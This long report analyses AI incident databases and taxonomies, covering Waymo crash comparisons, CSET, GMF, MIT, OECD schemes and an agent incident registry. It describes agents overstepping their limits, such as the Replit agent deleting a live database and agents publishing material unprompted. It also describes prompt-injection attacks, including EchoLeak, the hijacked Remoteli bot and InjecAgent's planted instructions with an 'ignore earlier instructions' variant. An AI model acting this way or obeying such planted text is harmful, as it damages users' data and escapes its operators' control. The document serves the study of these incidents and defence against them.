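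Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. If it did so by dividing by 0.68, the police-reported rate was about 2.56 per million miles. On that basis, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate without the correction, instead of 82% lower. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges it may not fit these cities.

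Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Nationally, human drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it compares them with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Using the human rate for crashes instead would make Waymo look over 70% worse relative to human drivers.

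Teoh and colleagues made a partly independent check, using Waymo's mileage but deciding for themselves which crashes a person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, they counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes, the latter close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which partly explains the low injury rate.

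### What carries over to software agents

A collection of agent incidents needs one field for the level of autonomy the agent's design allows and another for the level it was operating at when it failed, whatever autonomy scale the collection uses. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval before every command by default, but the user switches on automatic approval partway through a task and the agent then deletes a database. A record that gave only the default setting would wrongly suggest that the user had approved the deletion.

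A 30-second window would not suit agents, because an agent can run many commands in that time or work for hours after the last human decision. A more useful field would record the last decision a person made before the harmful action and whether that decision covered the action. The codebook should also distinguish a person who answers an agent's question from one who takes control. Otherwise, the field may reflect each company's reporting habits, as it did for Waymo and Cruise.

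Agents have no equivalent of the mile. Sessions, tasks, commands and running time are all possible units, and the choice can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Commands per session | 100 | 5 |
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Failures per 1,000 sessions | 10 | 1 |
| Failures per 100,000 commands | 10 | 20 |

Agent A fails ten times as often per session but half as often per command. Commands also differ in risk, as streets do, since reading a file is usually safer than deleting one. Waymo could adjust for location because mileage data for human drivers is public. Most agent logs are held by developers and the companies that run the agents, so a fair comparison would probably require both to publish how many commands of each type the agents ran and how many of those a person approved.

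Better logs would also reveal more failures, just as telematics reveals more crashes. A field for how each failure was discovered would help readers judge whether a developer with many recorded incidents has worse agents or monitors them more closely.

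## The AI Incident Database and its several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database keeps a short record of each event and lets outside groups classify the events under their own taxonomies, which they can change without altering the record. But human coders have classified only about a quarter of the incidents under each of the two current taxonomies that rely on them. A language model can classify every incident, though the figures may shift whenever someone changes the model.

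### A short record with classifications on top

The database grew from a spreadsheet in 2018 to 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. Several reports can support one incident record, which is the editors' summary of the event. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists seven fields in that record: a number, a title, a description, a date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Editors now also tag the systems involved. The record has no field for severity or cause.

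Those judgements are made in the taxonomies. McGregor (2021) argued in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that people can reasonably classify the same event differently, so the database supports several taxonomies instead of one official answer. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, the groups that contribute taxonomies are responsible for them.

The editing rules come from Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Editors save the complete text of each source, so later coders can return to the original wording even if the web page disappears. Several other rules affect how agent incidents enter the database and what anyone can count:

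- **Near harm.** An event counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, but usually not if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If Replit's own approval step had blocked the database deletion, the event would probably not have qualified.
- **Agents.** Editors use the tag "AI agent systems" only if the evidence shows a system carrying out a consequential task in several steps, through tools, permissions or delegated authority. A company's decision to call its product an agent is not enough.
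- **Older records.** Editors who change an old record for another reason don't have to research which systems it involved. A yearly count of the agent tag may therefore miss more incidents in earlier years.
- **Missing names.** Editors avoid "unknown" tags and either use a supported class, such as "scammers", or leave the name out. This keeps an uninformative label out of the totals, but an empty field doesn't show whether anyone looked for the answer.
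- **Dates.** Editors normally date an incident by when it happened, not when they added it. The totals for recent years can keep growing as editors find older events.

The agent rule should age fairly well because it depends on what the system did. The database's totals can still change without any new event, for example when editors merge two records for the same company. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a measure of exposure.

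### CSET's two versions of autonomy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, contributed the first taxonomy in 2021 and later replaced it with a second edition. Both divide autonomy into three levels, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* and *CSETv1 Charts*.

| First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|
| High: no human takes part in carrying out the action | Level 1: the system acts with no human oversight at the time |
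| Medium: the system decides and a human oversees the resulting action | Level 2: the system acts while a human actively watches and can override it |
| Low: the system supports a decision that a human makes and carries out | Level 3: the system makes a suggestion and a human chooses to proceed |

A crosswalk that matched these rows would misclassify some incidents, even though the rows look equivalent. Suppose a coding agent runs commands while its user watches and could stop it. Under the first edition, one coder might choose "high" because the user takes no part in the action, and another might choose "medium" because the user oversees it. Under the second edition, the incident is clearly Level 2. The Replit deletion fits "high" in the first edition, but its level in the second depends on whether Lemkin was watching, which is unclear from the public accounts. Level 1 is also the most autonomous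 level in the second edition, the reverse of the driving scale.

CSET's second edition covers a system's autonomy at the time of the incident, which car crash records often lacked. However, it also defines autonomy as a "capability to operate independently", which could lead a coder to record the autonomy the system was designed to have instead. An agent that seeks approval for some commands and not others has no obvious autonomy level.

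Coders using CSET's first edition recorded some missing information as a "no", marking "human lives lost" as false if they had no evidence of a death. The edition's severity scale also combined actual and narrowly avoided harm, so a "severe" rating could describe an event in which nobody was hurt. A separate field recorded whether harm had occurred, but coders marked it unclear for 44 of 100 incidents.

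The second edition defines AI harm more strictly, requiring a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. This changes the mix of incidents counted as well as the total. Among the incidents CSET coded, 21 of 28 in transport met the definition, but only 6 of 15 in education did. A chart limited to incidents that meet the definition would therefore understate education's share of the collection.

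Two CSET annotators code each incident independently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced disagreements between annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. The paper doesn't give a kappa, a standard measure of agreement, but an outsider may be able to calculate one because the database has published individual annotators' codes as separate layers, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*.

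### Known and potential causes

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy for public reports that say little about how a system works. An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then infers the method from technical knowledge and from the methods other annotators assigned to earlier incidents with the same goal. The goal and method help the annotator find the likely technical cause.

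Each label is either "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. The annotator attaches a passage from the report and can explain the choice. Rating confidence for each label, rather than once for the whole record, lets a reader trust the goal while doubting the cause. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential".

The procedure is weaker when technology changes, because annotators who use past incidents as a guide may assign familiar causes to a new kind of failure. The next annotator may then treat those labels as precedent. GMF also covers only technical failures. A scammer's deepfake may involve none, so annotators would have little to record about it under GMF.

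### Do technology categories go stale?

Sidhu and colleagues warn that a list of methods older than the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". GMF is a partial test of that warning. Pittaras and McGregor published it in November 2022, before today's language models, but it already had a label for transformers, and annotators can add new labels.

Under GMF, the Replit deletion would probably get the goal "code generation" and the technology "transformer", so it would not end up in "other". But a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice and a program that wrote scam emails would probably get the same technology label. That label now covers too many kinds of failure to tell them apart, which makes it about as unhelpful for spotting a new trend as a large "other" category. Sidhu and colleagues' example therefore fits a closed list better than an open one, but their broader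 point applies to both.

Technology is also hard to identify from public reports. In the AI Incident Database's *GMF* taxonomy, the most common "known" technologies are visual object detection (74 incidents), image segmentation and convolutional neural networks, which are mainly used to analyse images. "Transformer" is not among the top five "known" technologies, but it is the second most common "potential" technology (33 incidents).

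Labels for the failure itself seem to last better. GMF's "unsafe exposure or access", a known cause in 47 incidents, could describe an agent that had permission to write to a live database. Very broad labels for an AI system's function also last, but they do little to distinguish incidents. CSET's first edition divided AI functions into perception, cognition and action, and coders marked cognition in 80 of roughly 100 incidents.

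### The MIT taxonomies and their coverage

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, supplies two more taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 23 subdomains in the database's version and 24 in the one Sidhu and colleagues describe. The researcher Simon Mylius used a language model to apply both taxonomies.

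The AI Incident Database's *MIT* taxonomy was designed to classify possible risks, and it does little to separate actual incidents. Of 988 incidents, 958 (97%) are labeled "post-deployment", so the timing field barely distinguishes between them. "Lack of capability or robustness", the label on the Replit record, covers 253 of the 261 incidents in the area of AI safety and failures, so anyone looking for agent failures would have to search that one large group.

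The intent field also doesn't show whether there was an attacker. "Intentional" covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it applies when a company knowingly deploys a biased system. The 416 incidents labeled intentional are therefore not a count of attacks.

The table compares coverage. The second and third rows use the database's size in September 2024, when it had 759 incidents.

| Taxonomy | Coded by | Incidents | Coverage |
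|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | People | About 100 | All incidents at its launch in 2021 |
| CSET, second edition | People | 214 | 28% |
| GMF | People | 188 | 25% |
| MIT | Language model | 988 | Most incidents |

Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that none of the taxonomies covered the full database. Even the MIT total falls short, since the Replit deletion of July 2025 was already incident 1152. Some of those incident numbers belong to merged duplicates, however. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy covered every incident until the database outgrew it. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) now favours taxonomies whose owners will keep applying them to new incidents.

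Partial coverage matters most for trends. If annotators stop labeling incidents in 2024, a chart of their labels will show a fall afterwards, regardless of how many incidents occur. Researchers can use such a taxonomy to study the incidents it covers, but not to track agents released later.

### Coding every incident with a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate website, rates the harm in every incident in the database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the original version worked. A language model first summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the MIT categories. It then rated the severity of each harm from the list alone, because commentary in the reports had led to errors. The program also stored a short reason for each decision and a confidence rating for each incident, based on whether the reports contained enough information.

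That rating measures whether a report has enough detail for the model to choose a category, not whether the report is reliable. A detailed but false news story could therefore receive high confidence.

The tracker began with ten types of harm, based on CSET's work. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, it has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of 13. Each type has five severity levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it combines minor harm, no harm and harm that the reports didn't mention.

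In early spot checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tracker's maintainers now say that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promise an article with the details. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and their consensus is always right. Two experts would then agree in

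0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

A model that matched the consensus 68% of the time would meet the stated standard, but it would be wrong 32% of the time, compared with 20% for a single expert. The article would also need to compare individual experts with the consensus.

### Is revision now cheap?

Mylius says one reason to use a language model is that it makes incidents easier to reclassify. The original program needed two model calls per incident, so recoding 988 incidents would take about 2,000 calls. By contrast, American statisticians needed years to move death records to a new classification. Coders of agent incidents could also reread the saved reports to record distinctions that no earlier field captured, whereas Verizon could regroup old breaches only by the fields it had already stored.

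People still have to check the results. To estimate an error rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, they would need to code a random sample of roughly 250 incidents, and more incidents to check rare categories. The model also can't recover facts that the reports leave out, and public repositories usually omit the details of how people and agents interacted.

Changing the model that classifies incidents also makes them harder to compare across years. In April 2025 the tracker used "the latest version" of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. If maintainers use whichever version is newest when an incident arrives, different models will have classified incidents from different years, even though the categories look the same. Reclassifying every incident with the newest model avoids this problem but changes figures that people may already have cited.

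Maintainers can separate the effects of a new model and a new scale by coding the same incidents three times, as in this invented example:

| Model | Scale | Incidents rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 100 |
| New | Old | 120 |
| New | New | 108 |

The new model raises the count by 20%, and the new scale then lowers it by 10%. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would see an 8% rise and might conclude that little had changed. Maintainers need to measure the two effects separately while the old model is still available, and to store the exact model version with every value.

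### The OECD's reporting form and news monitor

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's common framework for people and organisations that report incidents. It started with 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database, and kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of the four or added essential details. The first rule makes the framework easier to match with existing collections, but it favours older concerns. A field for an agent's permissions, for example, would probably have qualified only as an essential detail.

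Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory, and the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* names four of them: a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and the incident. The AI Incident Database leaves severity and cause to its taxonomies, while the OECD requires severity and a causal link from everyone who submits a report, including people with no inside knowledge of the system. Sidhu and colleagues describe a more gradual approach in the European Commission's template, where reporters give the likely cause at first and the definitive cause in the final report.

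Autonomy is one of two criteria in the OECD framework's "task and output" section, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*. Perset and colleagues present autonomy as part of the description of the AI system. CSET's second edition covers autonomy at the time of the incident, so an agent whose user had changed its settings could have a different autonomy level under each scheme.

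In the OECD's news monitor, OpenAI language models examine about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and classify the articles about each one. If the labels differ, the event gets the most common one, so an event with two articles labelled as a hazard and one as an incident is classified as a hazard. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked news outlets to fill in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected.

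The OECD's incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably appear as a separate event. The monitor could therefore count news of a lawsuit or investigation months later as a new event, while editors at the AI Incident Database would add it to the original incident.

The OECD names the models it uses, which is more helpful to readers than writing "the latest version". But it says that its current method dates from November 2024 and that o3-mini writes the details, although OpenAI did not release o3-mini until January 2025. Either another model wrote the details at first, or the OECD later redid them. Readers could tell which happened if each record included a model name and date.

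## The Agent Incident Registry: which fields public sources can fill

Public sources usually show whether an AI agent's failure harmed anyone, how it was discovered and whether an attacker triggered it. They rarely list the tools the agent could use, and most don't show whether a safeguard worked. These findings come from the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026. Its 487 records cover only agent incidents disclosed since 2022, whereas the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover all kinds of AI.

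### How an event becomes a record

The registry belongs to Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for agents and employs Kumar and colleagues. Its team gathers leads from incident databases, lists of software flaws, researchers' write-ups, news reports and court filings. According to the registry's website, the team searches by source and never by type of attack, which should keep its categories from influencing what it finds. The team then compares titles, quotations, sources and codenames to find duplicates, and resolves them by hand. It merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Counting every candidate separately would have made the total 24% higher.

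Each record has a permanent identifier, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit deletion. The team never reuses a number, and if it merges two records, the old number leads to the surviving record. The team corrects records in place and logs the changes, so anyone reproducing the published figures needs the copy that Kumar and colleagues froze on 5 September 2026.

A record needs at least one source that the team has fetched and a sentence quoted from it word for word. According to the Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident*, the team quarantines leads that fail this test instead of deleting them. The rule keeps out rumours and half-remembered stories, but a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim. The OECD, for example, wrongly stated that Replit's customer lost data permanently, and a record could quote that statement accurately. The registry also keeps only short excerpts,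 so later coders will have less text to return to than in the AI Incident Database.

Each event, malware campaign or coordinated security advisory gets one record, however many people it affected. The deletion of one customer's database therefore counts the same as a research demonstration that led to more than 30,000 downloads. Verizon's VERIS researchers, by contrast, create separate records when an attack has two victims that need different protection.

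Totals for agent incidents vary widely with such rules. Mawson (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. The registry's total of 487 is probably higher partly because the registry also accepts flaws and demonstrations that harmed nobody.

### Six questions about each event

The registry's main fields ask separate questions that many incident lists run together.

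| Field | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Realized harm | Did a real party suffer the reported consequence? | Yes, no |
| Disclosure class | How did the event become public? | In the wild, responsible disclosure, research demonstration, safety failure |
| Causal role | Who or what acted? | The agent; a person acting on its output; an attacker targeting the AI; or the source only got a response out of it |
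| Autonomy | How independently did the agent act? | Assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous, fully autonomous |
| Attack surface | Which kind of system or component was involved? | Twelve values, such as coding agent, browser agent and memory store |
| Trigger | What set the event off? | Eight families, such as misuse, malicious component and physical environment |

"In the wild" covers attacks, misuse and campaigns observed in real use. In a responsible disclosure, a researcher tells the maker about a flaw so that it can be fixed. Most such flaws have harmed nobody by the time they are reported. The registry marks a demonstration as harmless, even on a live system, unless it affected a real party.

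Five responsible disclosures and research demonstrations had real victims, so a schema that inferred harm from how an event became public would have misclassified them. In one demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. In one disclosure, Microsoft's Copilot returned private code and working passwords from its cache.

The disclosure field mixes two kinds of information. Three of its values describe how an event became public, but "safety failure" means that no adversary supplied the trigger. A user, a journalist or the agent's maker could reveal such a failure, and the value doesn't show which one did. Separate fields for the route of disclosure and for adversary presence would fix this and make it easier to compare, for example, accidents that companies reported themselves with accidents that customers reported.

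When Kumar and colleagues study what agents do, the causal role field lets them leave out records in which the AI took no action, such as a case where an employee followed a chatbot's bad advice and caused harm. They flag borderline cases as debatable, so an analyst can check whether a result depends on them.

### Coding autonomy from the event

Coders record the highest level of independent action the agent showed in the event, regardless of what its maker advertises. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the boundaries between levels with three cases.

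EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker steal data by hiding instructions in an email. The registry codes Copilot as an assistant, even though the victim didn't have to click on anything, because it retrieved the email while answering a request from its user and had no continuing task of its own. Replit's agent is coded as semi-autonomous because its user had delegated the task but didn't approve each command.

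The third case is technically much simpler. In 2022 the recruitment startup Remoteli ran a Twitter bot that replied automatically to any post mentioning remote work. Users discovered that the bot would follow instructions in their posts, and in an example Willison quotes, one user got it to threaten the president. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* dates the hijacking to 15 September. The registry codes the bot as fully autonomous because it chose and published text in a continuous loop and no person checked the replies.

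A reply bot thus ranks above an agent that can write software and delete databases, because the field measures human involvement, not ability. CSET's second edition has no obvious level for agents that seek approval for only some commands, but the rule covers them too. If such an agent causes harm through a command that nobody approved, its approved commands don't lower the level.

However, the label "fully autonomous" is of limited use on its own. The Remoteli bot could post a tweet, while another agent with the same label might be able to move money. An analyst would need to know what each agent had access to in order to tell them apart.

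### The fields that stayed empty

The registry has a field for tool access, and its value is "unknown" in all 487 records. Several other fields did little better.

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool access | Unknown in 487 records (100%) |
| Whether a safeguard held | No information in 390 (80%) |
| Trigger | "Other" in 113 (23%) |
| The agent's authority, reversibility of the harm, financial loss | Too little information to use |

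The registry's website promises to tell security teams what an agent could access and whether a guardrail worked. Public sources seldom contain these facts. A researcher's write-up normally describes the path an attack took, not every tool the agent could have used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that current databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, because reporting to them is voluntary.

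Reversibility and financial loss can also change or emerge after the first reports. For instance, a coder who relied on the earliest account of the Replit deletion would have recorded the data loss as permanent.

When sources don't mention a safeguard, Kumar and colleagues record it as "unknown" rather than absent. That leaves 97 records with some information about whether a safeguard worked. These records are unlikely to be typical, because people rarely report a safeguard that worked. Even without this bias, the missing values would make an overall figure almost meaningless. If a safeguard failed in 60 of the 97, for instance, the failure rate across the whole registry could be anywhere between 12% and 92%.

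The 113 triggers under "other" are easier to fix. Coders first describe the trigger in detail, and a fixed rule then assigns that description to one of the eight families. The registry keeps the original description, so if many of the 113 turn out to share a mechanism, the maintainers can add a family and recompute the field without returning to the sources. They can't do this for tool access, because there is no underlying description to regroup.

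The registry could reasonably move the empty fields into an optional section of the schema for when a developer supplies logs, much as WHO's minimal model for patient safety has a basic and an advanced version. Volunteers would no longer have to enter "unknown" hundreds of times, and developers would still see what information to provide.

### Does harm rise with autonomy?

A generative AI system acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. The share rises steeply with autonomy.

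| Autonomy | Records | With realized harm | Share with harm | Share in the wild or safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% | 8% |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% | 56% |

The two right-hand columns are nearly the same. Harm occurred in 78 of the 94 in-the-wild events and safety failures, but in only 3 of the 242 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. Most records of assistants come from researchers who reported a weakness before any known harm, while more than half the records of fully autonomous agents describe attacks or accidents in real use. The groups would therefore show different shares of harm even if autonomy had no effect on harm.

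Health statisticians face the same difficulty when they compare an older population with a younger one. The New Jersey Department of Health describes the usual solution, direct standardization, which multiplies the rate in each age group by that group's share of a standard population and adds up the results. The registry can use disclosure classes in place of age groups. The cells below show how many records in each class involved realized harm.

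| | In the wild | Safety failure | Responsible disclosure | Research demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all 336 records** | 16.7% | 11.3% | 48.8% | 23.2% |
| Assistant | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 57 | 0 of 19 |
| Approval-gated | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 10 |
| Semi-autonomous | 24 of 35 | 16 of 17 | 0 of 74 | 0 of 43 |
| Fully autonomous | 17 of 17 | 13 of 16 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 6 |

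With the mix of all 336 records as the standard, the adjusted share for assistants is

(2/3 × 16.7%) + (4/4 × 11.3%) + (1/57 × 48.8%) + (0/19 × 23.2%) = 23%.

The same calculation gives 28% for approval-gated agents, 22% for semi-autonomous ones and 32% for fully autonomous ones. The gap between assistants and fully autonomous agents shrinks from 46 percentage points to 9.

Kumar and colleagues made their own adjustment on the full catalog of 487 records, using its mix of disclosure classes as the standard. They got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, again with no steady rise. These figures can't be compared directly with the original 8% and 54% because they describe a different set of records. The full catalog includes events in which a person acted on an AI's output or an attacker targeted the AI. It also includes 44 records of physical machines that don't use generative AI, because the registry's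 definition of an agent covers systems that drive. Of these 44 records, 43 involve realized harm. Safety failures make up 19% of the full catalog, compared with 11% of the 336 records, so a higher level of harm is expected in all four groups.

Both adjustments rest on very few records. The approval-gated group has only one in-the-wild event. If a coder had decided it harmed nobody, the group's adjusted share among the 336 records would drop from 28% to 11%. Among fully autonomous agents, one disclosure and the demonstration that reached 16 people's machines contribute 6 of the 32 percentage points. StatsDirect's *Direct Standardization* recommends at least 25 events in total and at least one in every category. Only the fully autonomous group meets both conditions.

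It may also be wrong to adjust for disclosure class at all. Unlike a person's age, which is a background fact, the way a failure becomes public can depend on what the agent did. If agents with more autonomy cause more damage, more of their failures will become public through victims and fewer through researchers. The adjustment would then remove part of the effect it was supposed to isolate.

The raw rise from 8% to 54% and the flatter adjusted figures are thus both weak evidence about whether autonomy makes harm more likely. The registry lacks the exposure data needed to settle the question, such as the number of sessions at each level of autonomy.

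### Mapping the records to OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published one for agents in December 2025. The registry maps its records to this list so security teams can search the records in terms they already use. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), placed EchoLeak under "agent goal hijack" and Replit under "rogue agents".

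Those labels can overlap. Under the registry's rules, "tool misuse" applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within the privileges it was given. Replit's agent could write to the live database, so the deletion seems to fit that category too. The registry allows several codes per record and lists the main one first. It has 964 codes across 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, and the other 36 records are marked as out of scope.

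The registry's rules can also broaden a category. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate rogue agents with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, but the registry also counts agents that an adversary operates. Its total for "rogue agents" therefore overstates the number that misbehaved unprompted.

Fixed rules assigned the codes for 175 records, while 271 retain at least one label that a curator chose earlier and 5 have a written exception. When OWASP revises its list, the maintainers can rerun the rules, but they will have to review the curator's labels by hand. The registry stores the reason and origin of each code, which should make that review much quicker.

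The website gives "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" as an example of a claim that users could check with a query. But in their paper, Kumar and colleagues advise against using the registry's counts to judge how common a mechanism is. A query could confirm the claim for the registry's records, but not for agent incidents in general.

### Failures without an attacker

The registry contains 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, and 87 of them caused actual harm. The failures include destructive commands and agents publishing material that nobody had told them to publish. The system itself acted in 82 of the 92. Only 38 of those 82 are among the 336 generative AI records, and the other 44 match the number of non-generative machines in the catalog, so nearly half of the 92 failures seem to involve physical machines.

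Kumar and colleagues used these cases to check what a well-known safety test leaves out. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, tested whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in material they read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a planted review tells the agent to book an appointment. The researchers combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions:

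17 × 62 = 1,054 test cases.

The attacks succeeded 24% of the time against an agent based on GPT-4, and 47% of the time when the attacker also told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

Every one of the 1,054 cases has an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database on its own. Mapped to the registry's attack surfaces, the cases cover three of twelve:

| Attack surface | User requests | Test cases |
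|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 7 | 434 |
| Browser agent | 7 | 434 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 186 |
| The other nine | 0 | 0 |

The number of surfaces depends partly on interpretation. Kumar and colleagues matched each user request to the kind of product that would handle it, but the test software is a general agent framework, so a literal mapping would put all the cases on one surface. InjecAgent contains no accidents under either mapping. Zhan and colleagues designed it to study attacks, so this isn't a defect, but it becomes a problem if a developer treats a good score as evidence of general safety.

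Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for accidents by varying an agent's workload, permissions and means of recovery, and the state of the system it works on, without any text from an attacker. Some newer benchmarks cover this kind of failure, including *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents for harmful results that the user didn't request and that a careful agent could have avoided. For example, an agent whose task includes deleting temporary files might also delete unrelated files in the same folder.

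*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a narrower definition. Where an agent's reasoning is available, it must show a coordinated effort towards a harmful outcome, which excludes ordinary mistakes. Public accounts of an incident seldom include that reasoning, so a coder usually couldn't apply this test to the registry's records. Public sources can support the paper's broader category, the absence of an adversary. A developer can use the registry to find kinds of accident worth testing for, but the number of records of each kind doesn't indicate how many tests to write for it.

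### Who chose the labels and what they could see

One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This works well for catching omissions and obvious slips, but it doesn't show whether two people would code the events the same way. A reviewer who sees "semi-autonomous" on a borderline case may accept it without considering which label they would have chosen on their own. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and report no agreement statistic.

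Fixing this would take fairly little work. Two new coders could label a random sample of 100 records, plus extra records from the rarer categories, without seeing the existing values. Autonomy and causal role would be the most useful fields to test, because both require judgement and the paper's main comparisons depend on them.

The collection also depends on who publishes. An independent research site supplies the largest block of records, and companies with well-organised disclosure programmes are more visible than companies that don't disclose incidents. The team searched in English. The 2026 records stop at 5 September, so a chart by year would understate the number of incidents in 2026.

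Much of what the leading developers know never reaches a public catalog. Three weeks after the cut-off, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Many came from internal tests, some of them meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. These incidents are not equivalent to the registry's 487 records, but a change in disclosure policy at one or two companies could add many records to the registry.

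Enkrypt AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Anaconda (2026), a software company, announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI to add security for models and agents to its platform. A registry full of agent failures could help sell such products. Kumar and colleagues disclose the conflict and say it is relevant to both collection and coding. They separate demonstrations from realized harm, which reduces the risk of exaggeration because most of the records in their main group involve no harm. But the company still decides which leads to pursue and how to settle disputed labels. A planned correction process, independent of the company, was not yet running when the team froze the data.

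Outsiders need access to the records to check those decisions. Kumar and colleagues supplied the frozen data and code with their paper and promised a permanent public archive once a publisher accepts the paper. In early September, the website still reserved all rights and asked people to contact Enkrypt AI before reusing the dataset.

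## Three ways to say where an agent failed

Failure locus was the hardest field to fill for the Replit deletion because accounts differ on whether the model or the platform failed. Three recent schemes handle this field differently. One traces a chain of causes, which usually requires logs that only developers have. Microsoft's red team lists types of failure, and added seven after about a year. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ask what the people involved could see, stop or undo. Their scheme suits public collections best, because two coders using it on public reports agreed closely. However, it explains less about why an agent went wrong.

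### A chain of causes

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan propose the causal scheme in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Like aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, it traces the final error back to earlier decisions. System factors come from how developers built the agent and are the same wherever people use it, while contextual factors are specific to one use. Both can lead to a cognitive error, a flaw in how the agent carried out its task, which is the last step before the harm.

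| Link in the chain | Subtypes | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data; learning methods; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompt, logs from filters and other scaffolding, training documentation, a change log for each version |
| Contextual factors | Task definition; tools; information | The user's prompts, the web pages and emails the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, errors and state before and after |
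| Cognitive errors | Observation; understanding; decision-making; action execution | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

The written reasoning and the record of actions can also help test the other two links. To rerun the event, investigators need the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and access to the system.

The paper illustrates the four cognitive errors with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. If the agent overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate, it has made an observation error. If it doesn't grasp that subscribers pay repeatedly and leaves out recurring billing, it has made an understanding error. Building its own card form instead of using the payment company's safer one is a decision error, and forgetting to handle failed payments is an execution error.

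These names describe visible flaws in what an agent does and don't assume a human-like mind. But one flaw can fit several names. An agent that leaves out recurring billing may have misunderstood subscriptions, or planned the billing code and failed to write it. Aviation coders had the same trouble with the forklift driver who misjudged a container's weight. The agent's written reasoning may show which happened, although it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

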